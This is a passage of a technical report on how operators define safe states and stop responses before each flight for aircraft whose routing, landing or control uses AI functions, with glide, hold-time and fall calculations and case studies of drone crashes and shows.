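# Defining an aircraft's safe state before each mission when AI helps to fly it

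## What a safe state is for an aircraft, and what is settled before take-off

Aircraft makers have begun to use machine-learned software for parts of flying, such as spotting other traffic, lining up with a runway or choosing a route. In this report, an AI function is software that advises on, plans or controls part of a flight and that engineers find hard to verify. Engineers can trace a conventional autopilot's behaviour back to written requirements, but they can do this only in part for a learned model, because much of its behaviour comes from the training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, acknowledged in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning that developers may not always manage to open the "AI black box", and that the remaining risk may then need separate treatment.

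One treatment is to decide in advance what the aircraft will do if the AI function fails, leaves its approved limits or loses its human supervisor. The aim is to reach a safe state, which is a condition in which the risk to people on board, in the air and on the ground stays acceptable, either for a stated time or permanently. Somebody has to choose that condition before take-off, because in flight there may be nobody with the time, information or radio link to choose it. The record of those choices is the safe-state definition.

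### What the AI function does on three kinds of aircraft

On a crewed aircraft the AI function mostly advises. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists camera-based traffic detection, visual landing and the detection of runway incursions among its concrete uses. Other assistants help with decisions. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* covers one from September 2026, FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that organises operational information for the crew, compares options and identifies uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still decides. If such a program freezes in cruise, the crew loses a convenience and may only need to switch it off and keep flying. If a visual landing aid fails in haze a few hundred feet above the runway, the crew has to climb away and make another approach using something else.

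The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft controls it from the ground over a radio link. Waller's examples of AI functions for drones include detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and finding obstacles on a delivery pad. If the AI function stops working, the remote pilot can take over, provided the link works. If the link drops as well (which operators call "lost link"), the pilot can't intervene, so the aircraft's response must already be on board.

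The most automated aircraft plan and fly most of the trip themselves while a person supervises remotely. Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the standards body ASTM, expect one person to oversee many aircraft and handle only what the automation cannot. That person may need time to work out which aircraft is in trouble and why. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role has to be workable, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

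### Safe state, response and endpoint

A response is what the aircraft does after a trigger, which is a measured condition or a command. The aircraft might hold, return, divert, land or end the flight. The endpoint is the condition in which the response is complete, such as being stopped on a runway or under the control of a pilot who has agreed to take over. "Safe state" describes the risk, which can change even while the aircraft behaves exactly as designed.

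Holding is the clearest case. An aircraft circling at a quiet spot, clear of traffic and towns, is in a safe state for as long as it can still leave the circle and land with fuel to spare:

hold time = (fuel on board − fuel needed to reach the runway and land − fuel that must remain after landing) ÷ fuel burned per hour

Suppose an aircraft enters the hold with 30 kg of fuel. It needs 12 kg to reach its runway, must land with 6 kg left, and burns 12 kg an hour while circling, so it can hold for one hour. If the wind shifts and the trip to the runway now takes 15 kg, it can hold for only 45 minutes, although nothing about the hold has changed. A hold with no time limit and no next step therefore only postpones the need to land.

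*Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022), from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, compares the state of a flight to a ball in a cup. The ball is stable near the bottom. It becomes unstable once at least one safety-critical quantity keeps moving towards its threshold and somebody has to act to bring it back. Read strictly, this makes every hold unstable from its first minute, because fuel only goes down. That is probably stricter than the Foundation intended, since its own examples are shrinking distances to terrain and to other aircraft. Still, the strict reading explains why a definition of "safe state" for aircraft needs the words "for a stated time", since a powered aircraft can stay safe indefinitely only on the ground.

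Reaching an endpoint does not guarantee safety either. An aircraft that comes down under a parachute has completed its response, but whether anyone was at risk depends on what was beneath it. A transfer to a human pilot is complete once the pilot accepts control, but the aircraft is still flying with whatever problem it had before. So for each response, the safe-state definition has to record both the endpoint and the conditions that keep the risk acceptable on the way there.

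### The operating boundary, from the airframe inwards

The operating boundary is the set of approved limits on where, when, in what conditions and with what authority the aircraft and its AI function may operate. These limits can be pictured as nested.

The widest boundary is what the airframe can physically do. Pilots call this the flight envelope, and its limits include stall at low speed, a top speed and a maximum altitude. Aerodynamics and structural strength fix these limits, whatever the written ones are, and the Flight Safety Foundation's note is mostly about the gap between the two. In its taxiing example, a procedure caps the speed for leaving a runway at 30 knots. That is too high in icing, when the aircraft may lose directional control at 20 knots, and stricter than necessary on a dry, gently curving exit, where it may keep control up to 45. The note also describes cases in which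 a crew can comply with every published limit and still run a risk their own company would reject, such as landing slightly fast on a short, wet runway with a tail wind. A written limit needs some margin inside the physical one, and the margin has to suit the day's conditions.

The operational domain lies within the airframe's limits and consists of the conditions for which engineers designed and checked the system, such as weather, light, traffic and sensor quality. EASA notes that aviation has always recorded operating conditions, but less formally than AI-based systems require, so it uses two terms. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the "AI/ML constituent", which is the learned model together with the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The ODD is more detailed. For a camera-based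 landing aid, the OD might require daylight and five kilometres of visibility, while the ODD would also specify sun angle, image brightness and the apparent size of the runway, with a range and a distribution for each. Developers use the ODD to select training data and later to check whether the data arriving in flight still fit the ODD.

Car makers and EASA use the term "ODD" differently. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that car makers use it for the conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the OD.

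How to write down an OD is still a fairly open question. An earlier version of that work, the preprint *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), treats it as a list of statements that each include or exclude a condition under scenery, environment or dynamic elements. The list is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing, which is hard to prove, and the preprint rules out a single list for all of aviation. Werner and colleagues tried their method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress precalculated data, and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and a more detailed ODD can still be incomplete.

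They also draw a requirement from EASA's guidance. The developer has to describe scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions, to show its limitations and fallback measures. This matters a good deal for safe states because engineers have to consider what happens outside those conditions while they are still specifying the AI function, well before anyone plans a particular flight.

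The next limit is the permitted airspace and the ground beneath it. A manufacturer can show that an aircraft flies well in a 15-knot crosswind, but the operator decides when, where and how to fly it, within the limits of the aircraft and those set by the regulator. European drone rules use the term "operational volume" for the block of air that the aircraft must stay in. Staying inside it protects the neighbouring airspace and people on the neighbouring ground.

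The AI function's authority is the innermost element. Blanks and colleagues repeat ASTM's definition of authority as "the power to give orders and/or make decisions". They separate it from responsibility, the duty to carry out an assigned task, and from accountability, the obligation to answer for what happened. In their view, only a human or a human organisation can be accountable, whatever authority the software receives.

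EASA sorts AI functions by how much they do without a person. In the version that EASA presented in September 2026, Level 0 functions gather and analyse information with no link to decisions. Level 1 functions assist a human who decides, Level 2 functions decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 functions operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA (2026) first included guidance on Level 3 in a draft that it opened for comment in June.

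Authority also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware by development assurance level, with A the most critical. In 2024 EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only where the AI/ML constituent contains no item at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would initially accept only level D.

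An aircraft can break one limit while staying well within the others, and authority is not a region of the sky, so it is inaccurate to picture the limits as nested inside one another. Haze may put the landing camera outside its ODD while the airframe, the airspace and the fuel are all within limits. The response to haze then has to work in conditions where the AI function does not, so it cannot depend on the same camera. Whatever flies the response needs a wider domain than the function it replaces. Run-time assurance, which monitors an unverified function in flight and switches to a verified one when needed, depends on this wider domain.

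### Which terms have a standard behind them

"Flight envelope" is a common aviation term. US federal regulations define "operational control" as authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight. "Operational domain" and EASA's version of "operational design domain" (ODD) are less settled, because they come from guidance that is not yet binding. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. Two industry standards with a similar notion of the ODD, ED-324 and ARP6983, were due for first publication in 2026, according to Werner and colleagues.

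"Safe state" comes from the engineering of industrial machines and road vehicles, where it can often mean standing still with the power off. "Operating boundary" and "safe-state definition" are convenient descriptive labels that group several established things under one name. "Governed operating boundary" and "pre-authorised safe state" are best treated as descriptive too, and nobody should cite either as a standard term without a clause that defines it. The nearest established wording for the boundary is the combination of the flight envelope, the operational domain and the operational limitations attached to an approval.

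The closest match to a safe state is the "predefined contingency actions" that Blanks and colleagues discuss. An operator would specify these actions in advance, and a regulator would approve them as part of the operator's procedures. Blanks and colleagues pose this possibility as a question and note a difficulty with it, which is that under current US rules only the pilot in command may depart from the regulations in an in-flight emergency. They leave open whether a pilot can make that decision beforehand by configuring how the aircraft reacts.

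### A mission to calculate with

An invented mission makes these terms easier to test. An uncrewed fixed-wing cargo aircraft flies between two airfields. It cruises 600 metres above the ground at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), or three kilometres every minute. Its glide ratio is 12, so without engine power and in still air it travels 12 metres forward for each metre of height it loses. A town lies near the route, and there is one alternate airfield. The radio link has a known gap on the route, where the remote pilot can neither see the aircraft's data nor send it commands.

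The AI function proposes a route and a speed but has no direct access to the control surfaces. A conventional autopilot flies the aircraft, and the remote pilot supervises.

The mission's AI level depends on whether the pilot has to accept each proposal before the autopilot follows it. If so, the AI function assists, and it belongs at Level 1. If the autopilot follows proposals automatically while the pilot watches, the function looks like Level 2. But EASA describes Level 2 as leaving the human with full oversight and the ability to override "at any time", and the pilot has neither inside the radio gap. On a plain reading, an AI function that keeps changing the route inside the gap is operating at Level 3 for as long as the gap lasts. The planners can accept Level 3 and assure the function accordingly, or they can withdraw its authority at the edge of the gap, so that the autopilot follows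 the last route the pilot accepted until the link returns. The second option looks far easier to justify, but the aircraft will then fly part of its trip on a plan that nobody can update, and the safe-state definition has to cover whatever goes wrong during those minutes.

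## Why a single stop command does not work in flight

When the red emergency button on a factory machine cuts the power, the machine mostly stays where it is, but an aircraft that loses power at 600 metres does not. A command labelled "halt" could switch off the aircraft's AI function, end its mission, cut its motors or stop its movement. The consequences differ for each, and also depend on the type of aircraft and the phase of flight, so a safe-state definition that contains only the word "halt" does not determine the outcome.

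### Stopping the AI function

Switching off the AI function leaves the motors running and the aircraft flying, so the outcome depends on what takes over the function's job. An airliner whose AI function only advises loses little during take-off or cruise, and at worst its crew must break off a landing. The cargo aircraft in the invented mission can tolerate the loss nearly as well, because its autopilot can keep flying the last route the remote pilot accepted.

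If a helicopter uses an AI function to choose its landing spot, switching the function off just after take-off or in cruise does little harm. Switching it off thirty metres above the ground is worse, because the helicopter is then descending towards a spot that nothing has checked and needs enough power to climb away.

Multirotors, drones that fly on several small propellers, can be the least tolerant of a stop command. They have no natural stability, so a computer has to adjust the motor speeds many times a second from take-off to landing. If a learned model directly makes these adjustments, switching it off without a replacement makes the aircraft tumble almost at once. Stopping the model is then safe only if a simpler, verified fallback controller can take over immediately.

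### Stopping the mission

An operator can also stop the mission, so that the aircraft abandons its delivery or display and goes somewhere to land. Soon after take-off, an airliner or the cargo aircraft has to fly a circuit before it can land, and the crew of an airliner above its maximum landing weight may also have to burn or dump fuel. A helicopter or a multirotor can often turn round and land within a minute or two. In cruise, all four can return or divert if they have enough fuel or charge.

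A stop command is ambiguous during landing because the flight is about to end anyway. A crew that takes it to mean "abandon the landing" will climb away and add several minutes of flying, which is bad if the command was given because fuel was low.

Returning can also cause accidents when many aircraft do it at once. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes this risk in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), its final report on a 2023 drone show at Docklands in Melbourne. The 500 quadcopters flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The pilot could command them to loiter, return to the launch site or land directly below, and could shut down the motors with a separate switch. According to the ATSB, a return command to the whole swarm would probably have caused multiple collisions, so pilots preferred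 to use it for single aircraft or small groups.

### Stopping the motors

For a multirotor, cutting the motors means a fall. Most multirotors have small propellers with a fixed blade angle, which can't slow the descent usefully once the power is gone. If we ignore air resistance, the fall depends only on the height h and the acceleration of gravity g, which is 9.81 m/s²:

fall time = √(2h ÷ g)

impact speed = √(2gh)

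If its motors stop at 100 metres, an aircraft falls for about 4.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 44 m/s, or 160 km/h. For a 10 kg aircraft, the impact energy is about 9.8 kilojoules (mass × g × height). If it was flying forward at 15 m/s when the motors stopped, it also travels nearly 70 metres before impact, so it may come down on ground that the person who pressed the button cannot see.

Without engine power, the other aircraft can use their height to descend under control. Aeroplanes glide, and helicopters autorotate. The helicopter pilot lowers the blade angle so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to cushion the touchdown. Autorotation needs some height or forward speed to begin with. The distances below assume still air and glide ratios of 12 for the cargo aircraft, about 17 for the airliner and about 4 for the helicopter.

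| Aircraft | Motors stop during take-off | Motors stop in cruise | Motors stop during landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing cargo aircraft | Can brake early in the take-off roll; from 100 m, glides 1.2 km | From 600 m, glides 7.2 km | From 100 m on a 3-degree approach, comes down about 700 m short |
| Helicopter | May be too low and slow to autorotate | Autorotates, covering about 4 m for each metre of height | May be too low and slow to autorotate |
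| Multirotor | Harmless on the ground; falls once airborne | Falls | Falls unless it has already touched down |
| Crewed airliner | Can brake early in the take-off roll; soon after lift-off, has to land roughly ahead | From 11 km, glides about 190 km | Usually comes down short of the runway |

In the landing column, the runway is close but still out of gliding range. On a 3-degree approach, an aircraft 100 metres up has 1.9 km to go, and the cargo aircraft can glide only 1.2 km. Approaches normally rely on engine power, so a motor cut that a crew could comfortably survive in cruise brings the aircraft down short of the runway, in whatever lies there.

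Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones lost motor power in the air on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, reports that the first had dropped its package and started to land when it cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second cut its power at 183 feet (56 metres). By the formula above, they fell for 3.7 and 3.4 seconds.

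Nobody had sent a stop command. The MK30's software shuts down the propellers after a landing, which is sensible for an aircraft with exposed blades. Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, caused the software to register a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power in flight.

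A command that is harmless on the ground destroyed two aircraft because the software misidentified the phase of flight. Some details of the cause are disputed. Bloomberg reported that rain had confused the sensors, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as showing no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the previous model had two metal prongs that pushed in on touchdown, and that its software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no prongs. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the sensors.

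The MK30 also has a response for trouble in the air. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* reports that a drone clipped an overhead cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. Amazon said that this triggered a "safe contingent landing", a feature that brings the aircraft down immediately. "Stop now" could describe either event, but only the Waco aircraft landed.

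In the third case, the motor cut was intended but failed. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), covers a 95 kg remotely piloted quadcopter that flew before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in July 2019. The aircraft had no satellite positioning and no return function. If the pilot lost control, a colleague was to type a command into a laptop, signalling an onboard relay to cut power to the flight controller. Without commands from the controller, the motors would stop and the aircraft would crash inside a cleared area.

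The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had limited the flight to about 20 metres above the ground and 11 m/s. An aircraft falling from that height at that speed would travel 22 metres forward in the roughly two seconds before it landed. The CAA calculated that in a straight drop from 20 metres, it would hit the ground with 18.7 kilojoules of energy. A 45-metre buffer zone separated the display area from the ground in front of the guests. The AAIB calculated that an aircraft heading for the guests at the 11 m/s limit would land inside the buffer only if the colleague activated the switch within 2.1 seconds. At 16.7 m/s, the maximum speed for the display in the operator's own documents, the colleague would have 0.7 seconds.

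The operator's procedure for a lost signal would take far longer than two seconds. The pilot was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while spotters looked for people and moved them away. The pilot was then to move closer to try to regain the connection. The pilot would say "kill" only if that failed, and the colleague would use the switch only if the aircraft was over clear ground. This last check already made the stop depend on where the aircraft was.

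Just over a minute after take-off the pilot lost control, and the kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entering controlled airspace at a holding point for Gatwick arrivals. When its battery ran out after about four and a half minutes, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area, but nobody was hurt.

The switch had its own battery and radio frequency, and the remote pilot said it had passed a test before the flight. But its radio link ran one way, so nobody would know the connection had dropped until they tried to use the switch. The relay also kept the flight controller powered whenever the switch lost power, so the aircraft would keep flying. The AAIB found the circuit boards badly made, with jumper wires instead of a printed circuit, and the failure of any one of those wires would have disabled the switch.

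A better-built switch might have prevented the climb, but cutting the motors would still not have been safe at every height, because the CAA's checks covered only a fall from 20 metres. If the switch had started working at 8,000 feet, the 95 kg aircraft would have fallen near the edge of Chichester.

### Stopping the aircraft's movement

Aeroplanes cannot stop in the air, because a wing's lift grows with the square of its airspeed. At half the speed and the same angle to the airflow, a wing produces a quarter of the lift. If the cargo aircraft stalls at 30 m/s in level flight, its wing can support at most 69 per cent of its weight at 25 m/s, and the aircraft sinks.

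The nearest thing to standing still is a circle, whose radius is:

radius = speed² ÷ (g × tangent of the bank angle)

At 50 m/s and 20 degrees of bank, the cargo aircraft turns with a radius of 700 metres. A command to "hold here" therefore means flying a circle 1.4 km across, which has to be clear of high ground and traffic. An airliner also has to keep moving, and it needs a larger circle.

Before each departure, airline crews work out a decision speed, up to which they can still abandon the take-off and stop on the runway. Above that speed, too little runway may remain for braking, so the crew normally continues the take-off even if an engine fails. If a 70-tonne airliner stops from 70 m/s, its brakes have to absorb most of about 170 megajoules of kinetic energy. During a landing, stopping becomes the right response after touchdown if enough runway is left.

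Helicopters and multirotors can hover in all three phases, but hovering uses energy quickly. The Docklands quadcopters carried 42.56 watt-hour batteries and could hover for at most about 26 minutes, using about 98 watts.

An aircraft also needs a position estimate to stay in place. Without one, it can hold its height and keep level, but the wind carries it away. Flying in formation requires a very accurate estimate, and the Docklands fleet used a ground receiver to improve the accuracy of its satellite positions from several metres to centimetres.

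On the night of the show, 14 July 2023, the fleet's positioning was fine, but the wind in the show area was more than double the aircraft's limit of 15.6 knots. Aircraft drifted out of formation and collided, and the pilot tried to command the whole swarm to loiter. The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any aircraft on the screen. Five seconds later, a second attempt reached every aircraft that still had a connection.

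By then loitering could not help much, because it meant holding position, which the aircraft could not do in such a wind. Some 40 seconds after the command, the control computer began to lose contact with almost 400 aircraft. Many were loitering, while others were trying to return or to land in place, which for most meant landing in the harbour. The operator lost 427 of the 500. The aircraft had received the stop command, but its effect depended on moderate wind, and the wind was now too strong.

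A similar command seems to have worked better at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. During a display at Sydney Harbour, 89 aircraft were lost in collisions with water and ground, with no injuries (ATSB, 2026). According to the operator, Skymagic, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, an "unforeseen" change in radio frequency after take-off had degraded the position estimates of some drones, which then began failsafe landings. The pilots sent a stop command that held the fleet stationary in the air, assessed the problem and then called the unaffected drones home.

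The failsafe was meant to take a drone with an unreliable position out of the formation by landing it, while the stop command was meant to give the others more time. If the stop command had cut the motors, the other roughly 900 drones would have come down too.

Even when a failsafe works as designed, its safety depends on what is below the aircraft. Clarke (2026), in *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, quotes Skymagic as saying that the 89 drones landed in the water. But Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge. Skymagic also said that no drone had crossed the show's safety boundary. For now, the explanation of what the commands did relies on the account of Skymagic, the operator. The ATSB expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

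### Why stopping works better for cars

Engineers who build automated cars use the term "minimal-risk condition" for the state in which a fallback manoeuvre ends. For a car, this is typically a stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of planning for self-driving vehicles, distinguishes methods that end the task this way from methods that keep the car safe while it continues its task. In one of the review's highway examples, a car stops after detecting that another car has cut in.

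Their mathematics helps to explain why a stop suits a car so well. They use the idea of a control-invariant set, a set of conditions that a vehicle can stay in indefinitely if it uses the right controls:

for every x in the set, some u exists such that f(x, u) is also in the set

Here x is the vehicle's present state, u is a control input such as braking, and f(x, u) is the state one step later. A parked car with its brakes on meets the condition indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues do not apply the condition to aircraft, but if x includes the fuel or charge on board, no powered aircraft in flight can meet it, because the aircraft keeps using that fuel or charge, which is also why it cannot hold indefinitely.

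Stopping can be unsafe for a car too, for instance in a tunnel or on a level crossing, but the car can often roll on to a better place and stays on the ground in the meantime. Two Australian roboticists, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, wrote in ScienceAlert after the Sydney show that an aircraft "cannot simply pull over", and that designers should make emergency landing possible throughout the flight.

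### What the EU's stop requirement means for aircraft

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a stop requirement that seems to have been written with machines on the ground in mind. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

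Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not bind aircraft makers directly. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists products, including unmanned aircraft, that already have their own EU safety laws. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted, only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI systems in those products, and Article 14 is not one of them. Its requirements apply to aviation through separate aviation rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

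If those rules repeat the wording, whether an aeroplane can comply in flight will depend on what "the system" means. If it means the whole aircraft, an aeroplane can comply only on the ground. The more natural reading is that the AI system halts, which is a reasonable requirement. On the cargo aircraft, a button could halt the AI function by disconnecting it, and leave the autopilot on the last accepted route. The aircraft would then be in a safe state for as long as its fuel, the weather and the traffic allow.

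That reading is harder to satisfy on a multirotor whose learned model controls the motors directly. The designer would need a fallback controller, since halting the model without one brings down the aircraft. The words "in a safe state" also seem to rule out simply cutting the motors over a town. Since the paragraph allows either intervening or interrupting, a command to divert could arguably satisfy it with the AI function still running.

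### The case for one button

There is a good argument for a single stop command that always does the same thing. It is simple and quick, a crew can practise it, and engineers can test it before every flight. Speed matters because the Docklands pilot lost five seconds by sending the first loiter command without selecting any aircraft, and the Airspeeder's crew would have had about two seconds in all. The strongest argument is that a single command can have its own wire to the motors, so that a faulty AI function cannot delay or reinterpret the command meant to stop it.

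Most of these advantages come from having one button, though, and they remain even if the button's effect changes from phase to phase. The operator can decide before each mission what the button will do in each phase. On the cargo aircraft, it could cut the motor while the aircraft is parked, and also apply the brakes early in the take-off roll. After lift-off, it could disconnect the AI function and start a return to the departure airfield or, later in the flight, a diversion to the alternate. The pilot presses the same button every time. The button then sends a contingency command, a short command agreed before the flight that selects one of the approved responses.

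Making the stop response depend on the flight phase makes it somewhat less independent, because a system on board has to determine which phase the aircraft is in. A button that relied on the MK30's faulty altitude reading could also have cut the motors at 66 metres. Zheng and colleagues likewise say of cars that a response based on an inferred situation is only as reliable as the inference.

The motor-cut setting should therefore require separate evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, such as a touchdown switch together with an airspeed near zero. If the sensors disagree, it is usually safer to assume that the aircraft is flying. The pilot also needs to see which response the button will select at that moment, or the button is no longer simple to use. An operator who wants the option to cut the motors in the air, as a form of flight termination, can put it on a separate guarded switch.

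An immediate motor stop is still the right response in some situations. Before take-off, it protects anyone who walks towards the propellers. Over an empty test range, it may be better than letting a faulty aircraft fly away. The two MK30s that fell at Pendleton hurt nobody. At Docklands, when one quadcopter began to fly away, the pilot told the copilot to shut down its motors. The operator had boats keeping other vessels out of the zone around the show, so a drone that fell there was unlikely to hit anyone, but one that kept flying could have left the zone.

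## The responses a safe state may include

A button that selects different responses in different phases is useful only if someone has worked out what each response requires. The table lists the usual responses from mildest to most drastic. None should depend on the radio link, because losing the link may have triggered the response.

| Response | What it needs | Endpoint | How long it stays safe | How it can fail |
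|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the AI function off | Fuel for the route; navigation and controls that work without the AI function | Planned landing | Until the flight reaches a task that only the AI function can do | Undetected traffic or weather |
| Restrict speed, height or authority | The same, plus margin above stall speed and terrain | Planned landing, or normal limits again | The same | The new limit removes a margin elsewhere |
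| Hold | Fuel, a position estimate, clear airspace | None of its own; another response must follow | The hold time, calculated from fuel | Strong wind, or staying too long |
| Return | Fuel, navigation, a clear route back | Stopped at the departure site | Until only the landing reserve is left | Headwind, or other aircraft returning too |
| Divert | The same, plus an alternate that is open | Stopped at the alternate | The same | The alternate closes or is out of range |
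| Land at a prepared site | Power or height to reach it, precise navigation, working controls, a clear surface | Stopped on the ground | During the approach, then indefinitely | Somebody is on the site |
| Make a controlled descent or ditch | Working controls, enough thrust or gliding speed, clear ground or water | On the ground or afloat | During the descent; afloat, until it sinks | Too little thrust, or people below |
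| Release a parachute | Height for the canopy to open, an intact line, clear ground downwind | On the ground | During the descent, if the area below is clear | The line breaks, or the canopy tangles |
| Terminate the flight without a parachute | An independent cut-off, cleared ground | Wreckage on the ground | Only while nobody is below | The cut-off fails, or acts needlessly |

The responses are listed by how much of the flight each one gives up, not by safety, which depends on fuel, wind and position at the time.

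### Continuing, restricting and holding

Continuing with the AI function off is a mild response only if the aircraft still has a plan to follow. The Airspeeder quadcopter that flew away at Goodwood had no such plan. According to the AAIB, its controller was designed to level the aircraft after a lost link and hold the throttle at its last commanded setting. A multirotor tilts to fly forward, and while tilted it needs more thrust than its weight to hold its height. If it returns to level with the throttle unchanged, the extra thrust makes it climb. That could explain the ascent to 8,000 feet, though other faults could too. The cargo aircraft in the invented mission would do better because its autopilot has a complete route to fly.

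A restriction trades one margin for another. If the cargo aircraft drops from 600 to 300 metres to avoid traffic, it halves its gliding range. If it slows from 50 to 35 m/s, it gains time to react but comes closer to its stall speed of 30 m/s. At 35 m/s, it would stall in a level turn at about 43 degrees of bank. The planners therefore have to check each reduced limit against the responses that might come next.

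Holding uses up the fuel for those later responses. With 30 kg on board, the aircraft in the earlier calculation could circle for an hour before leaving for its runway. Suppose the alternate is farther away and takes 18 kg to reach. With the same 6 kg reserve and the same 12 kg an hour, the aircraft can hold for half as long if it wants to keep the alternate available:

(30 − 18 − 6) ÷ 12 = 0.5 hours

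If the runway closes after 40 minutes, the aircraft has 22 kg of fuel left and would land at the alternate with 4 kg, which is below its reserve. If it closes after an hour, the aircraft would reach the alternate with empty tanks. Planners should set a time limit on a hold that allows for diverting to the alternate as well as landing on the runway, or state that they are giving up the alternate.

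### Returning and diverting

Going back to the departure airfield sounds cautious, but it can take longer than carrying on. The point at which both take equally long is:

distance from departure = route length × ground speed back ÷ (ground speed out + ground speed back)

Suppose the cargo route is 90 km long, with a 10 m/s tailwind. The aircraft's ground speed is 60 m/s outbound but would be only 40 m/s on the way back, so continuing and returning take equal time 36 km from departure. Halfway along the route, continuing takes 12.5 minutes and returning takes almost 19. A rule to return whenever the AI function fails would then add more than six minutes to a flight that already has a fault, and might take the aircraft back through the radio gap.

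Returning also requires navigation, and many small drones have only one way of navigating. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) reports tests from May 2023 over a 1,200-metre range with low hills at Fort Devens. Three of the working models had an automatic return function. All three returned using GPS, but only the Skydio X2D could also return using its cameras. The other two presumably could not return automatically if they lost satellite positioning. Three models are too few to generalise from, but the test is cheap and any operator could repeat it.

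Diverting may shorten the flight, but it requires current information about the alternate. Inside the radio gap, the aircraft cannot receive a message that the alternate has closed. The safe-state definition could require the remote pilot to confirm, shortly before the aircraft enters the gap, that the alternate is open. It could also state how long that confirmation remains valid.

### How far the cargo aircraft can glide

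If the engine stops, the choice of sites shrinks at once. From 600 metres with a glide ratio of 12, the cargo aircraft reaches at most 7.2 km in still air. That figure assumes a straight line and no height left over for lining up with a runway. With wind, the formula becomes:

distance over the ground = height × glide ratio × (airspeed − headwind) ÷ airspeed

If the aircraft glides at 40 m/s, it sinks at about 3.3 m/s and has three minutes before it reaches the ground. A 10 m/s headwind reduces its glide range to 5.4 km, and a 10 m/s tailwind increases it to 9 km.

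The aircraft also loses height when it turns. At 40 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the turn radius is about 280 metres and a half-turn is about 890 metres long. The wing has to produce extra lift in the turn, which adds drag and lowers the glide ratio to about 10.4 (12 × the cosine of 30 degrees), so the aircraft loses about 85 metres turning round. It also needs height at the end of the glide to turn into the wind and line up, and 150 metres is a plausible allowance for this.

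The next table applies these deductions to three sites. Each distance in brackets is how far the aircraft can get in that direction.

| Site | Simple 7.2 km circle | Still air | 10 m/s headwind on the route | 10 m/s tailwind on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate airfield, 6.5 km ahead | In range | Out of range (5.4 km) | Out of range (4.1 km) | In range (6.8 km) |
| Farm strip, 5 km ahead | In range | In range (5.4 km) | Out of range (4.1 km) | In range (6.8 km) |
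| Mown field, 4 km behind | In range | In range (4.4 km) | In range (5.7 km) | Out of range (3.1 km) |

All three sites lie inside the simple circle, but none is in range in every column. In a headwind, the aircraft gets farther by turning round, because the tailwind then adds more distance than the turn loses. Playing fields 3 km to one side, at the edge of the town, would be in range in all these winds, but they are excluded because people use them.

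A glide ratio of 12 is also optimistic if it is the aircraft's best. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, warn that an aircraft flying at its best-glide speed is prone to stall when it has no engine power or the wind varies. They treat that speed as the lower limit and aim for the midpoint between it and the maximum speed with flaps extended. This leaves more room for control but shortens the glide. *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026) describes a related method. An optimiser finds suitable descent angles for each combination of turn and steady wind, and the path planner may use only the resulting manoeuvres. The evidence comes from a simulated Cessna 182.

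### Choosing a landing site automatically

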